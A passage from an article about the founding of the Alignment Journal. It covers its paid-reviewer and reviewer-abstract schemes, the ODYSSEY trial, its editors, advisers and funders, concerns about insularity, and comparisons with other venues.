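The founders consider it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 on reviewing each paper, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That is easy to afford for a few dozen papers. But TMLR published 908 papers in 2024 and accepted 69% of those it reviewed, so it must have reviewed roughly 1,300. Reviewing them at $3,000 each would have cost nearly $4 million.

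Payment could also backfire. The founders cite Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Researchers who review out of duty might similarly start to ask whether $600 is worth it. Reviewers may quarrel with editors over what counts as excellent, and editors may be generous to their friends. Some people cannot take the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas, so the founders would let reviewers give it to a charity. They say they will change or drop the scheme if it does harm.

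### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders had already tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. They put the total at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors after the conference. This may mean that a journal should pay for the whole discussion and not just the first report, or only that the conference deadline had passed. The trial provides little evidence about whether payment works, because every reviewer was offered money, with no comparison group, and when the founders described the trial they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

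It is better evidence for reviewer abstracts. The founders had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers but saw very few, and they published three of the resulting abstracts. One is for a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about when large random neural networks behave like random functions. The anonymous reviewer called the main result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", an assessment that does not appear in the paper's own abstract.

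In another paper, Aryeh Brill modelled how general abilities might appear suddenly as AI systems grow. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper does not explain why the jump happens. Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in Abram Demski's paper on decision theory rest on strong assumptions and that the proofs might disappoint readers hoping for new mathematics. He still recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories.

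A newcomer could not easily get this information from the authors' abstracts. But the founders chose the examples to show what reviewer abstracts can do, so a typical one may be less helpful.

### The journal opens

By September 2026 the journal had announced its editors, advisers and funders and had begun inviting selected authors to submit. It planned to open to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. That day the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three.

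Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy; Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who has studied when an AI system would let people switch it off; and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. The seven advisers include Aaronson; Paul Christiano, who originated reinforcement learning from human feedback; and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

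Several of these people lead research programmes within its scope, so the journal could become a place where a small group approves its own work, as the special issues of the 2010s sometimes seemed to be. The founders have taken some precautions. An adviser can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors, and anyone can volunteer to review a paper on the public list.

The founders are also building software that uses language models to find reviewers in other fields. The Alignment Journal's post on AI argues that this is a good use of the models because an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. Reviewers may use AI but must disclose it, and the journal may give them an AI-written report once they have submitted their own. These measures will help with insularity only if outsiders agree to review, which is another reason to pay them.

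The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some support, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, contributes in kind. The journal does not charge authors. It is legally part of a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence but expects to become independent.

Donors who care about AI risk are paying for the review of research on AI risk, and the founders worry that academics may see the reviewers' fees as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. One founder thought the risk of bias from accepting AI laboratories' money would outweigh the benefit, but was more open to donations from individual employees. One year's funding is also short for an archive, though the founders have promised to keep accepted papers online whatever happens to the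 journal.

Early authors take a risk too. Scopus took almost three years to list TMLR. If the Alignment Journal's listing takes as long, its papers will not count at some universities until about 2029.

### Other dedicated venues

*SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment* had alignment in its title before the Alignment Journal did, but a title does not by itself attract a field's papers. Neither of the two journals that led Azmi and colleagues' count specialises in safety. *ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy* covers a different subject and is a more natural place for the papers on attacks and defences that the Alignment Journal's editors turn away.

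The Unjournal, which began with research in economics and policy, shows that specialists can review papers without a journal. According to Sciety, a website that gathers reviews of preprints, The Unjournal pays reviewers, publishes their evaluations and ratings, and lets authors submit the work to a journal at any time. In *Team Discussion* (April 2026), The Unjournal's staff asked whether they should cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

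An alignment theorist could then get a paid expert review and still publish in JMLR or *Philosophical Studies*. A paper published in the Alignment Journal can't also appear in another journal, because the Alignment Journal is archival, although it will consider a much expanded version of a conference paper. Its founders recognised that this would put off some researchers who were unsure about a new journal. But authors get a formal publication, which many of them need for a university job and which an Unjournal evaluation does not provide.
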